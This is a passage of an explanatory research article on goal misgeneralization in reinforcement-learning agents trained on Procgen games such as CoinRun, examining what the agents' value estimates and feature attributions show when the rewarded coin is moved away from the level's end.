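# What value estimates reveal when trained agents pursue the wrong goal in CoinRun, mazes and similar test environments

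## What is a value head, and how do the test levels separate reward from proxy?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for certain outcomes and adjusting it to collect more. The reward can shape behaviour only in the situations that training contains. If the rewarded object always sits beside a cue, an agent that heads for the cue gets as much reward as one that heads for the object. When conditions change, the agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than the intended objective, meaning whatever earned the reward in training. This is called goal misgeneralization. The proxy is the cue or outcome that coincided with the reward in training but no longer does.

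The standard examples are small video games. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. They called it "objective robustness failure", a term from the researcher Evan Hubinger. The final version, which appeared in 2022 with Langosco as first author, describes the same experiments but calls the problem goal misgeneralization.

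Most discussion of these agents concerns their actions, but each agent also outputs a running estimate of its future reward.

### The actor and the critic

At every step, the agent's neural network takes in a picture of the game. Its actor, or policy, outputs a probability for each possible action, and these probabilities determine the agent's behaviour. Its critic, or value head, outputs a single number, the value estimate for that picture.

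The number estimates a quantity with an exact definition. For a state s of the game and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the discounted value as

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward from the coming step, r₁ the reward from the step after it, and so on. The expectation E averages over everything that can happen if the agent starts in s and follows its current policy. V is therefore an on-policy value, meaning that it measures what this agent will collect given how it plays, which may be far less than a better player could collect from the same state.

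The agents in these experiments used γ = 0.999, a mild discount. A reward of 10 counts for about 9.0 if it arrives after 100 steps and about 6.1 after 500. In a game with a single prize, V therefore mostly reflects the probability that the agent gets the prize, with a modest deduction for the time it takes.

### How the critic's error reaches the actor

The critic exists to help train the actor. In these games the reward often comes long after the moves that earned it, so the training algorithm needs some way to grade a move before the reward arrives. It grades each move by its advantage:

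A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An action has a positive advantage if it does better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Nobody can look up the true Q and V, so the algorithm estimates the advantage with the critic's help. The simplest estimate uses one step of play, from state s to the next state s′:

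δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the agent steps to the right, no reward arrives, and the critic's output rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Then δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.85 − 0.80, or roughly +0.05. The rise in the critic's output therefore makes the step to the right more likely in future, as a reward would.

The same arithmetic shows how errors in the critic affect the actor. If the critic's output is the true on-policy value plus an error e(s), the one-step estimate for action a equals, on average, A(s, a) + γ e(s′) − e(s). The term e(s) is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't change the actor's average update. The term γ e(s′) does, because it depends on where the action leads. If the critic overrates positions close to a wall, moves towards the wall earn credit that no reward justifies. Schulman and colleagues state formally that the one-step estimate gives an unbiased update when V is the correct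 on-policy value and a biased one otherwise.

The algorithm adds up the one-step estimates over the following steps, multiplying each successive one by a further factor of γλ. The setting λ controls how much the actor's training depends on the critic. At λ = 1 the critic's errors cause no bias but the estimates are very noisy, while at λ = 0 only the first one-step estimate remains. The agents here used λ = 0.95, so the weights halve about every 13 steps, and a coin 100 steps away has a weight of around half a percent in the sum. Early in a long level, the actor therefore learns almost entirely from how the critic's estimate rises and falls over the next few dozen steps, and very little directly from the coin.

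The algorithm that uses these advantages is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO plays for a while, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes over the same batch of play. To keep those passes from pushing the policy too far, it removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% for these agents) away from where it stood when play began. Where the actor and critic share part of a network, PPO trains both at once by maximising one combined objective:

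(clipped actor term) − c₁ (V(s) − V_target)² + c₂ (entropy bonus)

The squared term moves the critic's output towards a target value for each state, and the entropy bonus encourages some randomness in the actor's choices. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weights of these two terms.

*Phasic Policy Gradient*, a later paper on the same family of games, describes a trade-off in sharing layers between the actor and critic. Sharing lets each use the other's features, but it also lets their objectives interfere with each other, which separate networks avoid.

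Once training ends, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, so an engineer could delete the value head without changing the agent's behavior. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the blog post that accompanied the 2021 paper, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) conclude that the policy could in theory choose actions that the value function rates as poor.

Under these formulas, a critic that responds only to the end wall can be perfectly accurate as long as the coin always lies beside that wall. Its error appears only when someone moves the coin, and by then training has ended, so no update will correct it.

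### The agents

Koch and colleagues used the same design for all their agents. The actor and critic share a trunk of layers, which is a residual convolutional network, a common type of image-processing network. It comes from an earlier system, IMPALA, but omits the recurrent parts that would have given the agent a memory. The trunk's output feeds two small feedforward networks, one for the actor head and one for the critic head.

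The agents have no memory and receive only the current frame as input, so the value estimate depends on a single still image. Anything that has left the frame affects neither output, and one frame doesn't directly show how fast the character is moving.

Training used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play, which took about 30 hours per run on one V100 graphics processor. The games come from Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed to test whether agents learn general skills or merely memorise levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they found that agents overfitted badly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels before performance on new levels caught up. Training here used ten times that number, so a failure on a new level is hard to attribute to memorised routes. The main PPO settings also match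 those that Cobbe and colleagues used for the benchmark's hard mode.

Under these settings, the training code normalises the rewards before the critic learns from them. The trained critic's output is therefore not in game points, so an output of 5 does not correspond to half of a coin's 10-point reward. Comparing outputs from the same critic is safer than interpreting their absolute values.

### The four environments

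All four environments are modified Procgen games. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses from 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary. The table gives the intended objective, the proxy and the change that produces the separated levels, in which reward and proxy no longer coincide.

| Environment | What the reward pays for | Proxy | Change in the separated levels |
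|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin at the far right | The end wall | The coin can be anywhere within reach |
| Maze I | Reaching the cheese in the top-right corner | The top-right corner | The cheese can be anywhere in the maze |
| Maze II | Reaching a yellow line | The colour yellow, if the designer meant the shape | A yellow gem and a red line replace the yellow line |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | Keys outnumber chests two to one, where chests had outnumbered keys two to one |

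In CoinRun, the character starts at the left and must get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin worth 10 points. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it and carried on competently to the end of the level. It sometimes touched the coin, but apparently by accident.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and added a control with an invisible coin. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible coin, which is strong evidence that this agent collected coins only when they happened to lie in its path. Both groups also found that the failure became rarer when training included some variation in the coin's position.

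**Maze I.** The character is a mouse in a maze of 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. After training with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

Koch and colleagues suggest the same explanation for CoinRun and Maze I: the proxy is simple in terms of actions. In CoinRun, an agent can move as far right as possible without detecting the coin. Results from the original benchmark are consistent with this for CoinRun. To measure what score was trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the picture masked out, and these scored about 5 points out of 10. A policy can apparently finish about half of the levels without seeing the game.

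The explanation is weaker for the maze. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi objected that navigating to a corner is much more complicated than always moving right. The mouse has to find its way around walls that differ in every level, so most of the skill it needs to reach the corner is also needed to reach the cheese.

In Maze II, the object's location varies during training too, so the agent can't rely on position. The test shows which feature of the object the agent has learned to follow. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. In the 2022 version, they trained it on a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent preferred the yellow object both times. The 2022 paper reports that it chose colour over shape 89% of the time (n = 102).

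That percentage is hard to interpret because the gem may have been the only object in the agent's input in many test levels. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the picture to 64 × 64 pixels made the line objects disappear about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler 5 × 5 maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents on the yellow line. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red, so the preference depended on the line's colour.

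Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels of the image. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will also respond to a green line, while one that relies on the red channel will not. The choice of channel is arbitrary and can change with the random seed of the training run. So although "prefers colour to shape" fairly describes the behaviour in the original test, it poorly describes what the network learned.

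Any reading of the critic in Maze II also depends on stipulating which test object is the real goal, because neither object gave reward in training. In CoinRun and Maze I, the training reward determines the real goal.

Koch and colleagues adapted **Keys and Chests** from Procgen's Heist, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. In training, keys were scarce and almost any key was worth fetching. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half had no use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it already holds.

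The researchers describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi proposed another reading, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and the reported behaviour does not clearly rule it out. Such an agent would still earn every reward, but later, and at γ = 0.999 the delay would reduce its discounted return only slightly. This environment separates reward from proxy less cleanly than the other three.

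### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can score badly in new levels because it can no longer play, or because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other objective. Koch and colleagues reserve their term for the second case. In CoinRun, they counted a failure of capability when the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, and a failure of objective when it missed the coin but reached the end.

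Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between losing skill and pursuing a wrong goal with a single agent in a 3D world, trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved smoothly round the obstacles, but it pursued the wrong goal of following its partner and scored much worse than if it had stood still.

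Their definition is also stricter because it requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it could perform the task after a little extra training. Without this condition, an agent that had never learned to reach a coin in mid-level might be mistaken for one that pursues the wrong goal.

Koch and colleagues define "goal" using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. The term makes no claim about what goes on inside the network. Both definitions therefore depend on what the agent does, which is the actor's output. They don't specify what the critic output as the agent ran past the coin. jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the critic still assigned the coin a high value at that moment or had, like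 the policy, come to favour the proxy. Their own readings suggested that it had come to favour the proxy.

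## What would it look like if the critic foresaw a reward that the policy missed?

When the agent runs past a coin, its critic outputs a value estimate for every frame along the way. Plotted over one attempt at a level, these estimates form a trace. A high point in the trace could mean several things, so it helps to work out beforehand what different critics would output in the same level. Four are worth comparing:

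- The correct forecaster outputs the true on-policy value. If the agent is going to miss the coin, its output is close to 0, however near the coin is.
- The coin-tracker outputs whatever a coin at that distance was worth in training.
- The wall-tracker does the same for the end wall and ignores the coin.
- The best-return critic outputs the discounted reward that a perfect player could still collect from the current position.

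PPO's objective trains the critic to predict the reward that the agent's own policy will collect. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives the critic's target as the advantage estimate plus the value the critic output during play. Both come from the agent's actual play, and no term in the objective refers to what a better player could have collected.

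In the training levels, however, all four critics output the same values. Suppose the coin lies beside the wall, 100 steps from the start, and the agent reliably gets there. Each critic's output then rises from 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, at the start to 10 at the coin. Their squared errors are equally low, so the training data provide no basis for choosing among them.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) write R for a reward given when the agent first gets the coin and R′ for one given when it first reaches the right-hand end. The two rewards are equal on the training levels, and the wall-tracker forecasts R′ exactly.

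### One level, four traces

If the coin is instead 40 steps from the start and the wall is still at 100, the agent jumps over the coin at step 40, reaches the wall at step 100 and stays there. For now, we assume that each critic has the whole level in view, that no obstacle threatens the agent, and that walking back takes as long as walking forward. A reward k steps away is then worth 10 × 0.999ᵏ. The table illustrates what follows from these assumptions and contains no experimental data.

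| Position of the agent | Correct forecaster | Coin-tracker | Wall-tracker | Best-return critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 9.61 | 9.05 | 9.61 |
| Step 20 | 0 | 9.80 | 9.23 | 9.80 |
| Step 40, above the coin | 0 | 10 | 9.42 | 10 |
| Step 70 | 0 | 0 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| Step 100, at the wall | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9.42 |

The coin-tracker's zeros after step 40 are a simplification. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so the critic never learned from a picture with the coin behind the agent. A real coin-tracker could output almost anything on such pictures.

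The best-return critic's estimate barely falls after the jump, because a perfect player would turn round. Going back for the coin is possible in at least some levels. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it, while an agent they had retrained to pursue the coin went back for it in the same situation. There is also plenty of time, since a level lasts up to 1,000 steps unless the agent dies or collects the coin first, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun.

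Regret is the best achievable return minus the return the agent actually gets. In this example, it is the difference between the best-return column and the correct forecaster's column, which is 9.6 at the start. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training an agent to approximately maximise expected reward can produce one that follows a proxy, if situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough during training. Standard CoinRun training had no such situations, so running to the wall caused no regret.

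In the table, the wall-tracker and the best-return critic never differ by more than 0.6 points, so with ordinary noise a researcher could hardly tell them apart using a single trace. Deleting the coin from the level works much better, because the coin-tracker and the best-return critic then drop to 0 while the wall-tracker stays where it was. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the critic's output with and without a visible coin in this way.

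### Accidental hits

The correct forecaster predicts zero at every step only if the agent is certain to miss the coin. In practice the coin often lies in the agent's path, and the actor's choices are partly random, so the same approach can end with the agent reaching the coin or missing it.

Agents often get the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple baseline that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also observed that the agent ran on past coins it had missed.

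The rate depends on how researchers score it, and Armstrong and colleagues note that theirs differs considerably from the earlier one. Some of the hits may also not have been accidental, because Langosco and colleagues' trained agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent would if it couldn't see the coin.

With a 59% chance of a hit, the correct forecaster would start at 10 × 0.59 × 0.96, or about 5.7, and fall to 0 once the agent had passed the coin. Its estimate would therefore also change around the coin. A rise in the value estimate as the agent approaches a coin may just be an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of hitting it by luck.

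To check whether the critic predicts reward that the policy tends to miss, a researcher can restart the agent many times from the same position, let it play on, and average the discounted rewards, which gives the on-policy value by definition. The critic predicts such reward only if its output is clearly above that average. The check is most informative when the coin is off the agent's usual path, because a critic that correctly predicts the policy's return and one that tracks the coin differ most there.

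An agent trained by Shah and colleagues could also serve as a control. After training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, it collected coins placed anywhere. A critic that tracked the coin would correctly predict this agent's reward, so the agent's value trace could show what tracking the coin looks like in a real network.

### How to read the size of a swing

CoinRun pays a single reward, so the on-policy value splits into two factors:

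V = 10 × p × D

Here p is the probability that the agent will touch the coin, and D is the average discount on the reward when it does. D changes slowly with distance. A guaranteed reward of 10 is worth 9.05 when it is 100 steps away and about 3.7 when it is the full 1,000 steps away. The agent would have to get about 690 steps closer to the reward for the estimate to double through nearness alone. If the estimate doubles within 20 steps, almost all of the change comes from a rise in the critic's estimate of p.

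Suppose an agent in an ordinary training level has a 70% chance of surviving to the coin, 100 steps away. The reward of 10, discounted over 100 steps, is worth 9.05, so the critic's correct output at the start is 0.7 × 9.05, or about 6.3. By the end, the correct output has risen to 10. Discounting accounts for less than one point of that rise, and the rest comes from obstacles the agent has passed. A critic can therefore be right to give a higher output near the end wall in training.

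The training code normalised the rewards, so real traces are not in game points. Langosco and colleagues based their code on Lee's repository *train procgen pytorch*, which aims to match OpenAI's Baselines library as closely as possible. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the library divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean. According to the ICLR Blog Track, the library then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10.

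The resulting unit is arbitrary because it depends on how long the agent takes to finish a level. Suppose the rolling sum restarts with each level, and every level takes 100 steps and ends with the coin. The sum is then 10 on one step in a hundred and 0 on the others, so its standard deviation is about 1 and the scaled coin is still worth about 10. If the levels took 25 steps, the standard deviation would be about 2 and the coin would be worth about 5. The unit also drifts during training as the agent gets faster and succeeds more often.

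The scaling doesn't change the shape of a correct trace. Every coin gives the same reward, so at any given moment dividing and clipping multiply all rewards by the same factor. Zero stays at zero because the method doesn't subtract a mean. Peaks stay in the same place, and an estimate that doubles in game points also doubles in the new unit.

Researchers can estimate the critic's approximate scale by reading its output just before the agent touches the coin in an ordinary training level, where the correct value is almost exactly the reward for one coin. This works less well for unfamiliar images. In the standard design that ICLR Blog Track describes, the value head is a linear layer, so its output can fall below zero or rise above the reward for one coin.

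### Two meanings of uncollected reward

"The critic anticipated a reward that the agent did not collect" could describe two different situations. In both, "anticipated" means only that the value estimate was high.

The critic's output may be high because of the real coin, which a better policy could collect but this policy runs past. The coin-tracker and the best-return critic both fit this description. Such a critic would contain information about the intended objective that the agent's behaviour doesn't show.

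The critic's output may instead be high because of the wall. The agent then reaches the wall, as the estimate implied it would, but gets no reward because the wall itself never carried one. The policy has therefore missed no reward there. This critic is the wall-tracker, and its error is evidence that it learned the proxy.

In both cases, a high value estimate is followed by no reward, so a researcher can't tell them apart from that pattern alone. It helps to check when the estimate peaks, which is at step 40 for the coin-tracker and step 100 for the wall-tracker. Testing whether the estimate depends on the coin when no wall is in view gives stronger evidence.

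If the critic's output rose at a coin in mid-level, that would show that the coin affects the value estimate, but not that the critic recognizes the coin as the source of reward. In training, a coin in the picture also meant that the end of the level was close, so the critic could have learned to use the coin as a sign of the end, much as it might use the wall.

A low output is also ambiguous. The correct forecaster's output stays near 0 beside a coin that the agent is bound to miss, so a network that detects the coin could still produce a low output.

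### A critic without memory

In the table, each critic was assumed to see the whole level. The real critic sees only the current frame, which shows part of the level, so it must give the same value to any two histories that lead to the same frame.

Once the coin scrolls out of the picture, the frame looks like one from the middle of an ordinary training level. In training, a frame without a coin always meant that the coin was still ahead, so a coin-tracker's output would return to its usual value for the middle of a level. The zeros in the table could last only while the coin was visible behind the agent.

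Training the critic on separated levels until it was as accurate as a single frame allows would not remove this limit. If half of all frames without a coin came from levels where the coin was still ahead, and the agent hit 59% of those coins, the best output for a frame without a coin would be about 3, before discounting. The critic would output 3 even when the agent had already passed the coin and the true value was 0. A value estimate that stays up after the agent misses the coin is therefore not evidence that the critic has a continuing preference for the coin.

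A single frame also shows little about movement. *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the official page for the Procgen package, notes that an earlier release of CoinRun drew the character's velocity on the image but the current one does not. When the character is in the air near a coin, the frame may not show whether it is rising or falling, and therefore whether it is about to hit the coin or pass over it.

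Langosco and colleagues used neither frame stacking nor a recurrent layer, two common ways to give a network some access to the past. Frame stacking feeds in the last few frames together, typically four in the Atari games that ICLR Blog Track describes. This would show the direction of a jump, but the coin would still disappear from the input a few steps after leaving the screen. A recurrent layer carries information from step to step, so it could in principle retain the fact that the agent had passed a coin.

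The critic doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input either. In *coinrun videos*, a set of recordings from Shah and colleagues' replication, the agent reaches the end without the coin and the episode eventually times out with zero reward. In the worked example, the agent spends the last 900 steps at the wall. The frames look much the same during those steps, so the wall-tracker would keep outputting about 10 until the level ended.

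The error would be easy to overlook. When no reward arrives and the estimate stays at 10, the one-step error δ is only 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01, even though the estimate is 10 points too high. If a coin-tracker's output fell from 10 to 0 as the agent passed the coin, δ would be −10. A search for sudden errors in the trace would therefore find the error at the missed coin but not the one at the wall.

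## What does the critic respond to when the coin is always at the end?

Interpreting a critic's value estimates on levels with a moved coin requires knowing what the critic responds to when the coin is in its usual place. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun and identified which objects on screen raise or lower its value estimate.

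They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Koch and colleagues used. Their network was smaller, with 5 convolutional layers instead of the standard 12. One final layer outputs both the value estimate and the scores for the nine actions, so the actor and critic share everything before it. They used the earlier release of CoinRun, which shows the character's velocity as two small squares in the corner of each frame.

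Hilton and colleagues interpret the value estimate as the discounted probability of finishing the level and express it as a percentage. The trained agent failed only about 1 level in 200, so the correct estimate depends mostly on how far away the coin is. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so for an agent that never fails, the correct estimate at the start is between about 61% and 95%.

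The critic receives only a partial view of the level, which usually isn't enough to determine the level's length. If 20 or 200 steps are equally likely to remain, the best estimate is about 90%. If the end of the level then comes into view 20 steps away, the estimate should jump to 98%. A good critic should therefore respond to signs of the end, which in ordinary levels include both the coin and the wall.

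### From a hidden layer to a coin feature

Attribution divides the value estimate among the things that produced it. Hilton and colleagues applied it to the third of the network's five convolutional layers because they found features there that matched objects in the game. At each position in the picture, this layer outputs 32 activations, one per channel. If A(x) stands for all of these activations for a frame x, and F for the rest of the network up to the value estimate, then the estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)).

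The method, called integrated gradients, scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual size. Along the way it measures how sensitive the estimate is to each activation, averages those sensitivities, and multiplies the average by the activation:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average sensitivity. The attributions, some positive and some negative, add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this frame and the estimate when the whole layer is set to zero.

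This gives a separate number for every channel at every position, which is too many to read. To group them, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames of play and put the attributions in a large table M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

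M ≈ W H, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a feature, made of a fixed mixture of channels. W gives the strength of each feature at each position. The method can't accept negative numbers, but attributions can be negative, so the researchers first put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the resulting features were close to a single channel.

The factorisation produces unlabelled features, so the researchers labelled each one by hand after cutting out patches of the picture where it was strongest. In one analysis with four features, the labels were a buzzsaw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and an agent or enemy moving right. They also factorised the activations themselves into 16 features, whose labels included a coin, a "long left-facing wall" and a short one. They then gave each feature a colour and laid the attributions over the game picture, frame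 by frame. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

The label "coin" is only approximate. When the researchers looked for the strongest response at each position separately, the coin feature also responded to the velocity square that indicates running right at full speed. It responded little in the left half of the picture, because the character is always in the centre and the coin was always to its right.

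### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

Hilton and colleagues also used the advantage estimate from training to find steps that turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. In a couple of cases, the network had detected an object that wasn't there.

In one case, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. If success is certain, the agent would have to get about 30 steps closer to the coin for the estimate to rise that much. The rise also covered 3 of the 5 percentage points left before 100%.

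This is stronger evidence than the coloured overlays that the critic responds to coins, because the picture changed while the agent's real prospects hardly did. The wall alone can't explain the spike, since a wall doesn't appear and vanish within one step. A critic whose estimates didn't depend on coins at all should not have produced it.

The false coin lay beside a wall, as real coins do at the end of a level, so the critic may have responded to the coin shape alone or to the combination of coin and wall. Testing the critic's response to the same shape in open ground would help separate these explanations, but Hilton and colleagues describe no such case.

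In the other case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, again for one step. That drop corresponds to roughly a one in ten chance of dying. The critic had mistaken the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also in the picture, but the character caused most of the drop. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

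Attribution was harder to interpret in the buzzsaw case. Most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and much of the total attribution did not belong to any named feature. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The method works less well on unusual images, which matters for anyone who applies it to a coin in an unusual place.

### Blinding the agent to hazards

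To check that the network uses these features, Hilton and colleagues removed two of them. If v is the direction of a feature among the 32 channels, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, without retraining the agent, so that later layers no longer received that feature. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the object that killed it. The last row shows the unedited network playing with invisible buzzsaws.

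| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature increased deaths from buzzsaws more than thirtyfold and hardly changed other deaths, which is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws. The researchers found the feature through its effect on the value estimate, but removing it also changed the agent's actions, so the actor and critic in this network both depend on it.

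Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It caused about 39% as many extra buzzsaw deaths as making the buzzsaws invisible, and further edits could not raise this above about 50% without damaging other abilities. The feature can still be genuine, but the network must also have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues reported no such edit for the coin. Counting failures would be a poor way to test one, because an agent that can't detect the coin may still run into it at the end of an ordinary level. It would be better to compare the value estimate near the end of the level before and after the edit.

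### A critic that memorised the levels

A critic can also use cues other than the coin and the wall. Hilton and colleagues trained another agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through the level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features mostly responded to background objects that have no effect on the game. Two such agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

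Raileanu and Fergus (2021) independently found the same pattern in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted PPO agents' value estimates over a single CoinRun level. The estimate rose almost in a straight line when agents were trained on 200 levels, but not when they were trained on 10,000.

Their explanation uses two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The opening frames show the same situation with different backgrounds, but the agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The right action is the same in both, but the correct values are about 98% and 95% of the reward. The critic can distinguish the levels only by incidental details such as the background. An agent trained on 200 levels did give the shorter level the higher estimate.

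More recent measurements also suggest that critics encode more of this kind of information than actors do. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of PPO agent on Procgen, one whose actor and critic shared layers and one whose actor and critic had separate layers. Compared with the shared features, the separate critic's features contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor's contained 20% less.

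Memorising gets harder as the number of levels grows. Hilton and colleagues' agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. On average, they accepted about 84% of features in agents trained on 100,000 levels and 20% in agents trained on 100. The ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative, partly because the smoothness of a value trace could reveal how many levels the agent had trained on.

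Koch and colleagues also trained on 100,000 levels, so their critics probably responded more to visible signs of progress than to memorised level lengths. If so, the coin and its surroundings were the likely signs that a level was about to end.

### The coin or its surroundings

Hilton and colleagues noticed that some attributions had an unexpected sign. Their best guess was collinearity, which means that when features always occur together, the network can divide credit between them in many ways. In their toy example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. In ordinary levels, the network could get this result either by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

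In that example, attribution would at least show which split the network had learned, but it can't when the coin's effect depends on whether the wall is present. Let c be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let w be the same for the wall. The table compares three invented critics, each of which adds 2 points when both are in view.

| Rule for the added points | Attribution to coin, both in view | Attribution to wall, both in view | Points for a coin with no wall |
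|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts separately: c + w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the pair counts: 2cw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough: 2c + 2w − 2cw | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated gradients raises c and w together from 0 to 1. As they rise, sensitivity to the coin grows from 0 to 2 in the second rule and shrinks from 2 to 0 in the third. It averages 1 in both, as in the first rule, so all three critics produce identical attributions at the end of an ordinary level, even though a coin in mid-level would add 1, 0 and 2 points to their respective value estimates.

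*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem. The proof covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. When these methods are applied to reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, nor does a zero attribution imply that the feature has no effect.

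The channel with the hand-written label "coin" may also partly detect the coin's surroundings, because nearly every coin in the training frames appeared at the end of a level. A positive attribution to the coin in ordinary levels therefore cannot show whether the critic responds to the coin or to its usual surroundings.

More frames with the coin at the end would do little to show what the critic responds to. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes strongly correlated features as observationally interchangeable. It shows that even with limited interventions, the number of samples needed to separate their effects grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is their correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that bound a hundredfold. An intervention that sets one feature independently of the other removes this difficulty.

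Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend changing the input and querying the model directly, which in CoinRun means deleting or moving the coin. The attribution tools also work on levels where the coin has been moved away from the wall, so the attribution for each can be measured separately.

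## Does the critic react to a coin that has been moved?

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin and applied the attribution tools from Hilton and colleagues' *Understanding RL Vision* to the new levels. They wanted to explain why agents ran past the moved coin even though the critic had appeared to value the coin in ordinary levels. Either the critic still responded to the moved coin and the policy did not, or neither did.

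The attributions came from Hilton and colleagues' 2020 agent and the failures from a different one, so the 2020 agent might simply have learned to seek coins. jbkjr and Langosco tested this by running the published 2020 network in levels where they had moved the coin away from the end. Like their own agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end unless it hit the coin by accident. They don't report how often it hit the coin, but the same network evidently attributed value to the coin in ordinary levels and failed to pursue it when it was moved.

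### Attribution after the move

In the separated levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. jbkjr and Langosco give an example but no count, so it's unclear how often it still did.
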